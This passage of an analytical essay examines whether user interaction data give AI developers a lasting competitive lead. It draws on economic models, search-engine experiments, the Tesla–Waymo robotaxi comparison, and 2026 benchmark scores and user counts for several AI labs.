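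The lead would be larger if data about one kind of question taught the model little about others. In Aouad and colleagues' theory, the lead on a given prompt depends roughly on how many relevant comparisons each developer has. If only one in a million comparisons were relevant, the incumbent would have 1,000 relevant comparisons and the entrant 100, and the lead would grow to about 3.7 points. A large user base should therefore help most with unusual requests. These estimates are extrapolated from experiments with an artificial judge, and real users' reactions are messier.

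The largest possible gain, *A*, also depends on the task. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) tried to improve models using the feedback implicit in people's follow-up messages, such as requests for clarification. Using the content of that feedback helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones. If this holds more widely, training on ordinary conversations may improve models least at the difficult work where leading developers compete.

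Better methods might extract more from ordinary use. *WildReward* (2026) reports that reward models trained on real users' interactions, without any human-annotated pairs of answers, performed as well as conventional ones or better. With only 4 or 8 billion parameters, they beat some models with 70 billion. This is good evidence that ordinary use contains a valuable signal. However, where the two kinds of reward model perform about equally well, a developer with few users can get much the same result by paying annotators.

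Quality scores can also misrepresent the value of the data. A smart thermostat soon learns when its owner likes the house warm, and further data add little. According to Hagiu and Wright, this helps explain why Google's Nest faces strong competition. A driver-assistance system might reach 90% accuracy with moderate use and need far more to reach 99.99%, but the extra accuracy is extremely valuable because lives depend on it. Measuring *k* therefore means testing how much users value the differences between models trained on more and less data.

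### How fast data go stale

A billion user interactions give a developer less of a lead if most of them are too old to be useful. Valavi, Hestness and colleagues (2021) measured this decay in *Time Dependency, Data Flow, and Competitive Advantage*. They trained small language models on 100 megabytes of Reddit text and tested how well the models predicted later posts. They then calculated how much text from the later date would have produced equally good predictions. If 50 megabytes would have been enough, the old text had lost half its value.

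The half-life was about 8 years for Reddit as a whole. It was about 3 years for discussions of world news, 4.6 for politics, 12.8 for technology and more than 100 for history. In related work, Valavi, Hestness and colleagues (2022) prove in *Time and the Value of Data* that even an unlimited supply of old data can be worth no more than a limited amount of recent data. They conclude that a large archive is a weaker barrier to entry than it looks, and that adding old data can make a model less accurate.

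But data going stale helps an entrant only against a rival whose advantage comes from having started earlier. Suppose the incumbent gathered 1 billion interactions over ten years, at 100 million a year, and the entrant gathered 100 million in the past year. If data lose all their value after a year, the two firms have the same amount of useful data. If the incumbent gathered the whole billion in the past year, it still has ten times as much as the entrant. Valavi and colleagues argue that fast decay makes a larger user base more valuable, because more users supply more fresh data. Radsch (2026), in *Layered Data Layered Power*, similarly argues that market power increasingly comes from shaping how future data are generated and who can get them.

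In Prüfer and Schottmüller's model, the market tips even though only the previous period's users count. The model also allows quality to decay. With the values used above, their proof of tipping still works if products keep more than about 90% of their quality from one period to the next.

The Reddit figures probably understate how fast interaction data age, because AI products change faster than people's conversations. Meta's reward model went out of date within about three months, and the training data for Cursor's Tab went out of date within hours. In both cases, having many current users gives a company an advantage that an old archive can't, though a rival may have enough users to keep its own model up to date.

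### When new base models reset the contest

A new base model changes *b*, and its effect on the incumbent's lead depends as much on who can use it as on how good it is. If both firms adopt it, the change cancels out and the incumbent keeps its lead from data. If only the entrant has it, the entrant may move ahead. An open-weight model such as Kimi K2.5 can help a small developer catch up with a rival's base model, but not with the rival's interaction data.

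A better base model may also reduce *A*, the most that data can add, because it can already do some of what its predecessor would have learned from users. If *A* falls from 20 points to 5, an incumbent's lead of 8.2 points shrinks to about 2. Something similar happened in speech recognition. Dragon, once the most popular program, became more accurate the longer a person used it. Then, as Hagiu and Wright describe, developers used existing collections of speech to train systems that could understand new speakers with little or no further training, and many companies began to offer such products.

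A data lead takes time to build, so it matters how often developers replace their base models. If it takes two years of use to gain 8 points and a new base model makes most of that learning unnecessary every year, the lead never reaches its full size. Some data will still be useful after the change. A developer can give old prompts to a new model and may be able to reuse annotators' judgements, but it can't use the old model's actions as on-policy data for the new one. It could measure how much carries over by training each new base model with and without the interaction data collected from earlier ones.

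### Learning about one customer

The analysis so far covers across-user learning, but within-user learning can also keep customers using a weaker product. Suppose *k* is 10 million and the entrant's base model is 5 points better, so its product is 3.4 points better for a new customer. If the incumbent's product has become 4 points better for an existing customer by learning from her history, she is still 0.6 points better off staying. The incumbent could therefore keep most of its market share for years after losing its lead in capability.

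Hagiu's example of within-user learning is a business's customised version of ChatGPT, which improves as employees use it without improving OpenAI's general model. In Hagiu and Wright's model, the condition for winning is the same for within-user and across-user learning if the learning curves are the same, but the winner earns less from within-user learning. Customers who look ahead realise that leaving will get harder as the firm learns more about them, so they demand a lower price in return. Such foresight is more plausible for a company negotiating a large contract than for someone trying a chatbot, even though the chatbot's memory of past conversations may become a reason to stay.

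Both kinds of learning together protect an incumbent best. A customer who expects to become tied to a product has reason to choose the one that other people will also use and improve. Hagiu and Wright show that this can keep people with an inferior incumbent even when its product and its rival's are both free and nothing else prevents switching. They suggest that Google's search engine probably benefits from this effect.

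Pooled data can also improve personalisation. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) describes a method that represents each person's preferences as a weighted mix of a few patterns learned from many people. More data from the group made those patterns more accurate, although using more than six patterns brought diminishing returns. A company with many users could therefore adapt better to a new customer, even before it knows much about that person.

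## What do search engines and self-driving cars show about the value of usage data?

Economists' models assume a learning curve, and researchers have measured parts of a real one in web search. When someone types a query and clicks a link, the engine can move that link up the list for the next person who types the same words. Popular queries such as "weather" soon attract enough clicks for any engine. Rare queries are harder, because a small engine may receive them once a week or never, while a large one has received them many times. An engine can partly make up for this by using clicks from similar queries. Cliqz, a small German search engine, used clicks from "Lady Gaga hits" to help answer "Lady Gaga best hits".

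### One algorithm with different amounts of data

Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2022), in *How important are user-generated data for search result quality?*, ran an experiment with Cliqz that comes close to the test missing from Meta's and Cursor's reports. One of them, Jens Prüfer, also co-wrote the model of how data can tip a market. The team drew 1,000 queries at random from each of five popularity groups. Cliqz produced results for all 5,000 with the same algorithm, using twelve different amounts of click data. Human assessors rated these results, and Google's and Bing's for the same queries, on a seven-point scale without knowing which engine had produced them.

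For the most popular 5% of queries, the quality of Cliqz's results began to level off once it used a fifth of its data. On popular queries, its results were about as good as those of Google and Bing. On rarer queries, which made up 74% of traffic, its results were much worse than theirs but were still improving when Cliqz used all its data.

Since the algorithm never changed, this is strong evidence that a shortage of data was holding Cliqz back on rare queries. It is less clear how much better Cliqz could have become with more data, because the experiment stopped at the amount Cliqz had and its larger rivals also used different algorithms. Cliqz didn't retrain its algorithm for the smaller amounts of data, so the experiment may exaggerate how badly an engine designed for scarce data would do.

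How rare a query is depends on how many users the search engine has. Klein and colleagues counted queries made during one week in April 2020 by people who had Cliqz's software, and each query in the rarest group appeared about once. An engine with a thousand times as many users would receive many of those queries often.

Cliqz had its own search engine, but its browser and Firefox extension also recorded, in anonymised form, users' searches and clicks on other engines, including Google. A company that controls the browser can therefore learn from clicks on a rival's results. Even so, Cliqz announced shortly after the experiment that it was closing.

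### When a company loses the leader's suggestions

Smaller companies can also borrow from the market leader directly. Lei, Chen and Sen (2026), in *Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities*, studied a Chinese technology company whose app suggests queries as people type. The company ranked its own suggestions together with others fetched from the leading search engine. In a trial with more than 2.3 million users over 108 days, it removed the leader's suggestions for a randomly chosen group and left the ranking algorithm and interface unchanged. The click-through rate on suggestions fell by 4.6%.

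The effect on the search results was smaller. Lei and colleagues estimate that a 10% fall in clicks on suggestions lowers clicks on the top search result by 1.85%, so a 4.6% fall would lower them by a little under 1%.

The loss also shrank with time, from 8–9% in the first three weeks to about 4% in the last few. It was smaller for queries on which the company had more search data of its own. Lei and colleagues infer that relying on the leader had slowed the company's own learning, though they call the evidence suggestive. A trial of a few weeks would have overstated the long-run value of the leader's suggestions by a factor of two.

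However, about half of the initial loss remained after sixteen weeks, even though the product had around 100 million monthly users. This suggests that even a very large company can lack data that the leader has. But the leader's suggestions reflect its algorithms as well as its data, and the trial cannot separate the two. Borrowing those suggestions is more like distillation than like getting the leader's raw records.

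### Would better results bring more users?

Both of these studies are about quality, but a flywheel also requires better quality to attract users. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does. Google has about 90% of the world market for web search. US antitrust authorities attribute this partly to its data and partly to contracts that make it the default search engine in browsers and on phones. Google attributes it to the quality of its product and argues that extra data bring only modest gains.

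Allcott and colleagues recruited American desktop users in the spring of 2024 and recorded their searches through a browser extension. The final sample was 1,461 people, nearly all of whom used Google. The researchers randomly assigned them to several groups.

The researchers required one group to choose a search engine and guided them through the settings. Only 1.2% of the Google users in this group chose Bing, so the rest stayed with Google for reasons other than the effort of switching. The researchers offered another group $10 to use Bing for two weeks, and 58% of Google users switched. When asked to choose again, this time without payment, 33% of these people kept Bing. Many had found it better than they expected.

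A third group got $10 to make Bing their default for two days, with no reminder to change back. Of those who accepted, 46% were still using Bing two months later. In a follow-up survey of people who had stayed, 38% said they preferred Bing, and 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or couldn't be bothered.

The researchers also made Bing worse for some users by reversing the order of the links on each page. These users rated Bing's results lower, but its market share fell by only 3.4 percentage points, a change too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of this size. The true drop could be as large as 9 points, but even that would be small given that the best results were at the bottom of the page.

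### What Google's data would do for Bing

To find out how much data improve results, Allcott and colleagues used Bing's internal records. They followed 43,991 queries that were new to Bing for a year and measured how often people clicked the top result as searches accumulated. People who search for a news story on the first day may click more than those who come later, whatever the quality of the results. The researchers therefore counted only the changes in clicks that came from changes in Bing's ranking. They estimate that after *n* searches the click-through rate has risen by

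β(*n*^(1−θ) − 1)/(1 − θ),

where β, the value of additional data, is 0.0056 and θ, which sets how quickly the curve flattens, is 0.9458. When θ equals 1 the curve is exactly logarithmic, so each doubling of the data adds the same amount, and this estimate is close to that. Going from 10 searches to 100 raises the rate by about 1.6 percentage points, and going from 1,000 to 10,000 raises it by about 2.0 points. The first gain takes 90 extra searches and the second takes 9,000, so each additional search is worth far more on a rare query. More than 38% of Bing's searches over a year were for queries that people typed fewer than 100 times.

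The researchers estimate that access to Google's data would raise Bing's average click-through rate from 23.5% to 24.8%. They combine this estimate with their results on users' behaviour to predict how various changes would affect the market. The table covers searches on US desktop computers and assumes Google and Bing are the only search engines. Consumer surplus is the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it.

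| Change | Google's share | Change in consumer surplus, per user per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | – |
| Google shares its data with Bing | 88.9% | +$0.01 |
| Chrome asks new users to choose an engine | 87.6% | +$0.07 |
| No frictions | 75.7% | +$5.92 |
| No frictions, and Google shares its data | 75.6% | +$5.94 |
| Bing is the default for two weeks, then users choose | 74.2% | +$0.06 |
| Bing is the permanent default | 50.0% | −$72.91 |

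"Frictions" here means the effort of switching, inattention and mistaken beliefs about quality. Removing all three would roughly double Bing's share, from 11% to 24%. The effort of switching has a negligible effect. Inattention matters more, since about a third of users never reconsider their search engine. Beliefs matter most for market share, because many Google users underestimate Bing and never try it. Correcting those beliefs alone would cut Google's share by 9 percentage points.

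Allcott and colleagues also estimated the strength of the flywheel. When users move from one engine to the other, the change in data alters the quality of both engines, which leads some more users to move. This feedback added only about 1% to the original shift. If a new default moved 10% of users to Bing, the improvement from their data would bring in roughly another 0.1% of users.

The researchers say this part of their work is more speculative than the experiment. It relies on strong assumptions and on queries that were new to Bing, and it leaves out mobile phones, where switching may be harder. How strongly users respond to quality is also uncertain, although data sharing still had only a minor effect when the researchers assumed the strongest response consistent with their experiment. The model also leaves out Prüfer and Schottmüller's main worry, that a rival without data will stop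 investing.

### Data can improve a product without moving its users

The difference in size between Cliqz and Bing helps reconcile the search studies. Cliqz was a tiny engine that lacked data on most of what people searched for, while Bing is the second-largest engine and already has a great deal of data. If each addition of data improves results less than the one before, the smaller company gains more from the same extra data, so Google's data might greatly improve the results of an engine like Cliqz but barely change Bing's.

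But even a much better Cliqz might have attracted few users, since people who have never tried a search engine don't know that it has improved. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires leading search engines to share search data with smaller ones, and there are similar orders elsewhere. This sharing may well improve rivals' results and still leave market shares almost unchanged.

Search provides good evidence for the flywheel thesis's claim that more use improves quality, at least for rare queries, but little evidence for its claim that better quality attracts more use. Google's dominance is therefore weak evidence that a data advantage builds on itself. Users may respond more strongly to quality in other markets. A company that pays for thousands of coding-assistant licences has more reason to compare products than someone using a free search engine, and more people whose job is to do so.

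### Tesla's customers and Waymo's robotaxis

Self-driving cars look like a natural test of whether the company with the most users wins. Tesla has sold millions of cars equipped with cameras, and it offers owners a driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), that drives while they watch the road. An owner who takes the wheel gives Tesla feedback, much as a programmer does by rejecting an AI's suggestion. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs a fleet of a few thousand robotaxis. They use several kinds of sensor, including lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and drive on roads Waymo has already mapped. Tesla's robotaxis use cameras without lidar, radar or high-definition maps.

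Waymo leads Tesla by a wide margin in driverless service, although Tesla should be ahead if the volume of usage data decided the contest. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Waymo averaged 3.90 million miles a week with nobody at the wheel between April and June 2026, about seven times the 558,000 Tesla drove in its best week up to mid-October. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the race "was never a real contest" after Tesla drove 438,000 driverless miles in Austin in one week, compared with 406,000 for Waymo. Lambert points out that Musk was comparing Tesla's best week with Waymo's average from the spring.

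Compton (2026) reported in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* that Waymo was operating in 14 cities by September. Popa (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* that in November the company was still providing more than half a million trips a week without using freeways.

Tesla is growing quickly from a small base. Its robotaxi fleet has grown from about a dozen vehicles in June 2025 to more than 1,300. The company announced its first million unsupervised miles in early September (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*). On 2 December it announced 10 million autonomous miles, though Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it is unclear whether that total includes trips with a safety monitor on board. Waymo took ten years to drive its first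 10 million autonomous miles.

Data from customers' cars may be one reason for this speed. But Tesla also started its service later, when AI methods were much better, and it runs most of its robotaxis in Texas and Florida, which restrict them less than other states do.

### How safe are they?

Waymo compares its crashes with the number human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance on similar streets. In 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, it counted 82% fewer crashes that injured someone and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death. It had 3 of these more serious crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers.

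Waymo made these calculations itself, but they are based on crash reports it must file with the federal regulator, and it publishes enough detail for others to check them. The calculations exclude freeways. In February, Fortune (2026) quoted the transport researcher David Zipper as saying that nobody yet knew whether a robotaxi trip was more or less likely to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver. That doubt is now hard to sustain for injuries on the streets Waymo serves, but it remains reasonable for minor collisions, freeways and other companies.

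Tesla's robotaxis have not driven far enough for a similar comparison. In July 2026 the company reported "zero notable incidents" in more than 380,000 unsupervised miles (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in Austin is 3.25 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, human drivers would average about 1.2 injury crashes over the same distance and would have none about 29% of the time, so Tesla's clean record is only weak evidence of safety.

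Tesla's earlier record was worse. Carscoops reported that its robotaxis had nine crashes in about 500,000 miles between July and November 2025, which is 18 per million miles. The cars had safety monitors on board, and Tesla had redacted much of the detail from its crash reports, according to TechSpot. Waymo's rate in California in the third quarter of 2026 was 6.0 per million miles, counting even slight contact (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). These rates come from different regulators, places and years, and nine crashes are too few for a precise estimate.

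### Does more driving make Waymo better?

The California figures, which Hubbard took from the state regulator, are mixed. Waymo's collision rate fell from about 10 per million miles in the second quarter to 6.0 in the third. But its cars needed help from remote staff as often as before, about once every 200 miles.

A robotaxi company can also collect more driving data without attracting more customers. Waymo drove 18% more miles in California than in the previous quarter while giving 3% fewer rides, and nearly half of its miles had no passenger. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that Waymo was preparing to enter new areas. Whatever the reason, the extra miles did not come from a better product attracting more use.

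Rare situations are a problem for self-driving cars as well as search engines. Waymo stopped its freeway rides in May 2026 after its robotaxis drove into construction zones. It recalled the software in 3,871 vehicles, and rides resumed in late July. On 5 November three of its cars drove into a closed section of a freeway near San Francisco, and the next day another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. California then banned Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company paused freeway rides everywhere, as Popa describes.

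Waymo had known about this fault for half a year and had already tried to correct it. Meta fixed its Hindi problem with a modest set of examples, but construction zones differ from one another and change daily, and a single mistake by a car may cause a crash. Millions of customers' cars pass far more construction zones than a few thousand robotaxis do. Tesla's data should therefore help most with this problem, but the mileage figures do not show whether it does.

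### What the comparison can and cannot show

Waymo attributes its lead to its methods. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls multiple types of sensor "indispensable". Srikanth Thirumalai, who wrote it, argues that better AI alone is not enough and that relying on a single AI system to do all the driving is risky, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). The post also describes turning a driver-assistance system into a fully autonomous one as a "false summit", which Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla’s self-driving* interprets as a rebuke to Tesla. Waymo has a commercial interest in this view, and Tesla's recent growth is evidence against the strongest version of it.

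Tesla's huge customer base was not enough to put it first in driverless service, and Waymo got there without one. This does not show that data matter little, because the companies also differ in their sensors, maps, software and years of experience, and probably in how much risk they accept before removing the human driver. With only two companies and so many differences, we cannot tell how much any one difference contributed to Waymo's lead.

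Miles driven are also a poor measure of how much useful data a company has. Waymo's cars record distances that cameras can only estimate. When a Tesla owner takes over, Tesla can tell that the owner disagreed with the car's driving, but not what the car would have done next. A driverless car has no driver to take over, so its records include the results of its own decisions. Tesla may have many more miles and still have less of this information.

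Either company could measure the value of its data much as Klein and colleagues did with Cliqz. It would vary only the amount of data and test each version of its system on the same difficult situations, including construction zones.

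## Do the AI developers with the most users have the best models?

There are a few more AI developers to compare than the two self-driving companies, and independent testers score their models soon after release. If the flywheel thesis is right, the developers with the most users should usually have the strongest models. In late 2026, user numbers and model strength matched only loosely. OpenAI and Google ranked high on both, but Anthropic had the top-scoring model with far fewer users than ChatGPT, while Meta had about a billion users and a model well behind the leaders.

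### Users and scores side by side

Most of the user counts below are the companies' own figures, as compiled in The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. In early December, OpenAI reported more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which relays a Bloomberg report.

The scores come from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 of the index in October. It combines nine tests and gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. About 60% of the index uses private questions or hidden answers, so developers cannot easily train for it.

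| Developer | Users of its AI product | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.2 billion a week (December 2026) | GPT-6.2 Astra | 61–65 |
| Google | 1 billion a month (mid-2026) | Gemini 4 Neon | 61 |
| Meta | 1 billion a month (May 2025) | Muse Wonder | 44 |
| Anthropic | about 245 million a month (outside estimate, May 2026) | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 |
| SpaceX | 117 million a month (March 2026) | Grok 4.6 | 31 |

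The range for OpenAI's score comes from the scores of the developers ranked directly above and below it. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks Anthropic's model first with 65, and Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) ranks Google's third with 61, behind Anthropic and OpenAI. SpaceX released a stronger model, Grok 4.7, in September.

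OpenAI counts users more strictly than Google and Meta do. It counts people who use ChatGPT in a given week, while Google and Meta count anyone who uses their assistants in a month. Google and Meta also put their assistants into products that people already had, such as Android phones and WhatsApp. The research firm Sensor Tower, which applies one method to every app, estimated that Gemini had 662 million monthly users in May 2026, when Google was announcing 900 million. Its estimate for ChatGPT was 1.1 billion. User counts also don't measure how much useful data a developer gets. A programmer who leaves an agent working for an hour produces a much longer record than someone who asks about the weather.

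Chinese developers are hard to compare this way because several of them publish their models' weights. Anyone can then run the model, and whoever runs it gets the records of that use. Moonshot, which has no social network or phone system to promote its products, scored 46 in October with Kimi K3.1 Pro, slightly above Meta's Muse Wonder.

### Meta's billion users

Meta's large number of users has not put it close to the front. Meta AI reached a billion monthly users within 20 months of its launch, less than half the time ChatGPT took to reach a billion weekly users. But in November, Meta's Muse Wonder was 21 points behind Claude Fable 5.2.

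Price explains little of this. Fable 5.2 is very expensive to run, at $26.54 per task on the index, but Muse Wonder isn't cheap either, at $6.95 per task according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). Gemini 4 Neon cost $6.44 and scored 17 points higher than Muse Wonder.

The 21-point gap overstates Meta's weakness, because Meta also has a stronger model, Muse Wonder Full, which it offers only to subscribers of its coding product. It scored 56 on the older version of the index in mid-October, two points behind the leader, as Chen reported in *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (2026). Two weeks later Artificial Analysis switched to harder tests. Anthropic and OpenAI then held the top five places and Google came next with 50, so Muse Wonder Full presumably scored 50 or less, at least 8 points behind the leader. It still scored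 highest on one of the nine tests, which covers reasoning about professional documents.

Meta's rank has also changed a lot, while the size of its audience has hardly changed. In early September, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Meta third among all developers, behind Anthropic and OpenAI, and Google seventh. By mid-November, Google was third. Most of that change must be due to something other than audience size.

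Meta may have the wrong kind of data for these tests. Training on conversations made its AI characters more engaging but not more capable in general. People who chat with an assistant inside WhatsApp or Instagram probably give it few of the long, difficult tasks that make up the index.

### Does coding use explain Anthropic's lead?

Sensor Tower estimates that Claude had less than a quarter of ChatGPT's monthly users in May 2026. Until autumn 2025, Anthropic trained on consumers' chats only if they opted in. A feedback loop in which more consumers lead to better models therefore does not easily explain Anthropic's lead.

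Claude's audience is growing fast, though. Similarweb, another firm that estimates app use, estimated that Claude's mobile app had 9 million monthly users in August 2025 and 157 million a year later. Better models may have attracted those people. If so, AI users respond to quality more than search users did in Allcott and colleagues' experiments, which would support the flywheel thesis. But most of this growth came too late to explain how Anthropic's models first became good.

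Defenders of the thesis can reply that the kind of use matters more than the number of users. Coding gives clear feedback, because the code runs or fails, its tests pass or fail, and the programmer keeps or deletes the result. A coding agent also leaves a record of every file it opened and every mistake it undid. A million such sessions could easily improve a model more than a billion casual chats. The gains might carry over to office work, which also involves planning long tasks, using software and checking results. On this view, Anthropic is ahead because its users generate the most informative data. Its coding agent, Claude Code, was popular by April 2026, when it was taking customers from Cursor.

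This is the best case for the thesis, and part of it is probably true. But Anthropic does not train on business customers' data unless they agree, and much professional coding happens on business accounts.

The scores also fit the argument poorly. If coding data had put Anthropic ahead, its lead should be widest in coding. But on Artificial Analysis' separate Coding Agent Index, which tests a model together with the software that runs it, Gemini 4 Neon scored 59 in November, while Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 58 at roughly twice the cost per task. Among cheaper models, Meta's Muse Ember scored 46 in Meta's own coding agent, and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 37 in Claude Code. Anthropic did have the best result in October on FrontierCode 2.0, which measures whether a project's maintainers would accept the model's changes, but only by 46% to 42%. Kimi K3.1 Pro led another coding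 test, Terminal-Bench 4.0.

The clear signals that make coding data useful also make it easier to train coding models without users. If a computer can check whether a program works, a developer can invent practice tasks and grade the answers automatically. Cursor had plenty of users, yet it trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it used for the model's predecessor, mainly to give the model harder problems.

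### How Cursor came to need a buyer

Cursor had the kind of data that should be an advantage under this argument. Four MIT graduates founded Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, in 2022. It reached $100 million in annual recurring revenue in under two years, according to The Decoder's *Musk's SpaceX bets $60 billion on Cursor to fix xAI's coding gap*. By June 2026, more than 3,000 customers were each paying at least $100,000 a year.

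But Anthropic and OpenAI, Cursor's main suppliers of models, also sold their own coding agents, and Claude Code in particular drew customers away. If accumulated interaction data strongly protected a company from rivals, Cursor should have been hard to compete with, since it had many programmers as users and years of data on their reactions. Despite losing customers, Cursor still increased its annualised revenue by half between February and the end of April 2026.

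Cursor responded by concentrating on agents and building its own model, Composer 2.5, on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The result was impressive for a company without a base model. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 scored 63 on the version of the Coding Agent Index then in use, compared with 67 for Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code and 65 for GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex. Composer 2.5 came first on one of the index's three tests.

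Interaction data may have contributed to that score, but Cursor had also continued Kimi's initial training on a large collection of code and rewarded the model for short, elegant answers in simulated environments. When the model made a mistake, such as calling the wrong software tool, Cursor gave it written advice as well as a score. The result shows how much skilled post-training can improve an open-weight model, but not how much of the improvement came from interaction data.

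To go further, Cursor needed more computing power than it could get. In April 2026 it agreed to train models on SpaceX's hardware, and SpaceX got an option to buy the company for $60 billion, or pay it $10 billion if it decided not to. Cursor dropped a funding round that would have valued it at $50 billion. SpaceX took up the option in June, two trading days after its own shares began trading, and paid in shares. The purchase took effect on 14 August, according to a regulatory filing that Verdict cites.

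### How the joint models scored

In July, before the purchase went through, SpaceX's AI division (formerly xAI, now SpaceXAI) released Grok 4.5, the first model it had trained with Cursor, as Moon reported in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (2026). The division trained it on tens of thousands of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to 钛媒体's *SpaceXAI联手Cursor发布Grok 4.5，面向编程与智能体任务*. Grok 4.6, which Cursor called "an early look at what we can now build together", followed in August.

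These models were a big improvement. Grok 4.6 scored 61 on the older index, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and two points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026). That was 23 points above Grok 4.3, and Grok 4.5 had already gained 18 of those points. In a post that appears in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 tops CursorBench at $2.81 per task, far below rivals* (2026), Elon Musk announced that Grok 4.6 had also taken first place on Cursor's own coding benchmark, with 70.8% to Claude Fable 5's 70.5%.

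Grok 4.6 did worse on harder tests. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6* reports that the model scores 31 on version 5 of the index, where the median for comparable models is 44. Its standing fell between August and November because the older tests had too few difficult tasks to separate it from its rivals, not because the model got worse.

Cursor's benchmark changed in the same way. Grok 4.6 had beaten GPT-5.6 Sol on the previous version, but on the newer one, which has longer tasks, it scored 40.4%, just below Sol. SpaceXAI ran Grok 4.6 at a lower effort setting this time, which may explain part of the difference. Grok 4.7 scored 46.3%, still behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 51.8%.

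SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) also reports that Grok 4.7 beat Fable 5.1 in electrical engineering, by 64.0% to 56.4%, and on a test of legal work, by 19.6% to 6.7%. In coding, it lost on Cursor's benchmark and by a wider margin on Terminal-Bench 4.0. If programmers' interaction data were the main source of Grok's strength, we would expect it to lead in coding and trail in law. SpaceXAI chose which tests to publish, so these results are suggestive at best.

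Grok is also much cheaper. SpaceXAI charges $6 per million tokens of output, compared with $50 for Fable 5.1, so a developer who cares about cost could reasonably call Grok the better product. The two companies had been training together for only about five months when Grok 4.7 came out, so these scores may have come too early to reflect the value of Cursor's records.

### Computing power, staff, methods and money

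Cursor brought SpaceX its engineers and training methods as well as its data, and the joint models also used a large number of chips. Any of these could explain Grok's improvement, as well as differences between the other developers.

Computing power has a large effect even after training. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 on the index at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, where each task costs ten times as much. The model and its training data are the same at both settings, yet the 23-point difference is bigger than the gap between Muse Wonder and Claude Fable 5.2.

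More computing power during training also seems to help. SpaceXAI built Grok 4.7 on a larger base model and trained it longer with reinforcement learning on harder tasks, and its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 rose from 20.3% to 38.0%. But hardware alone isn't enough. Cursor describes SpaceX's fleet of AI chips as the largest in the world, yet Grok 4.6 is still below the median.

SpaceX may have lacked staff. Its AI division had lost dozens of engineers and people who worked on training data, and Musk had filled gaps with employees from Tesla and the satellite business Starlink. In March 2026 the division hired two former Cursor executives, Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg. The Decoder describes the purchase as an exchange of computing power for talent.

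The effects of talent and user data on model quality are hard to separate, because engineers who have spent years studying users' reactions know which training methods worked and which signals were misleading. A rival that hires them gets some of what they learned from the data without the data itself.

Google is the best example of progress that user numbers cannot explain. Its top score on version 5 of the index rose from 50 on 27 October to 61 on 18 November, after it had released four models in seven weeks. Its audience can't have changed much in those three weeks. Google may have found a better way to use data it already had, but then the improvement came from the method.

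Capital helps explain which companies are in the table, since all of them can spend billions of dollars on AI, but it does little to explain their order. SpaceX doubled its capital spending to $20.7 billion in 2025, with the largest part going to AI, and made a net loss of $4.94 billion. Yet on the day SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, Musk told Cursor's staff that the AI division had fallen behind its competitors, according to The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*.

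### What can a comparison of five companies establish?

A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree, from 1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite ones. For *n* companies it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *d* is the difference between a company's two ranks. By users, the order is OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceX, if Google counts as second and Meta, with its older figure, as third. By score, it is Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceX. Anthropic's ranks differ by three places, SpaceX's are the same, and the others' differ by one. The squares add up to 12, so ρ = 1 − 72/120 = 0.4.

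That correlation is positive, as the thesis predicts, but it is very weak evidence. If users and capability were unrelated, an agreement at least this close would still occur about 26% of the time, in 31 of the 120 possible orders.

The result is also unstable, and choosing a different month or set of companies can make it seem to support or contradict the thesis. The correlation is zero with Artificial Analysis' September ranking of the same five companies, in which Google was last. If we leave out Anthropic, the November correlation is a perfect 1.

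Even a strong correlation between user numbers and model quality would not show that having more users improves models, since good models also attract users. Large companies also tend to have more chips, researchers and money as well as more users, and five companies are too few to separate the effect of data from the effects of these other advantages.

A huge audience does not guarantee a leading model, as Meta's case shows, and a developer can take the lead without the largest audience, as Anthropic did. These cases don't rule out the claim that a particular kind of data matters a great deal. To test that claim, we would need to know how many coding sessions each developer is allowed to train on, and we can't learn that from user counts.

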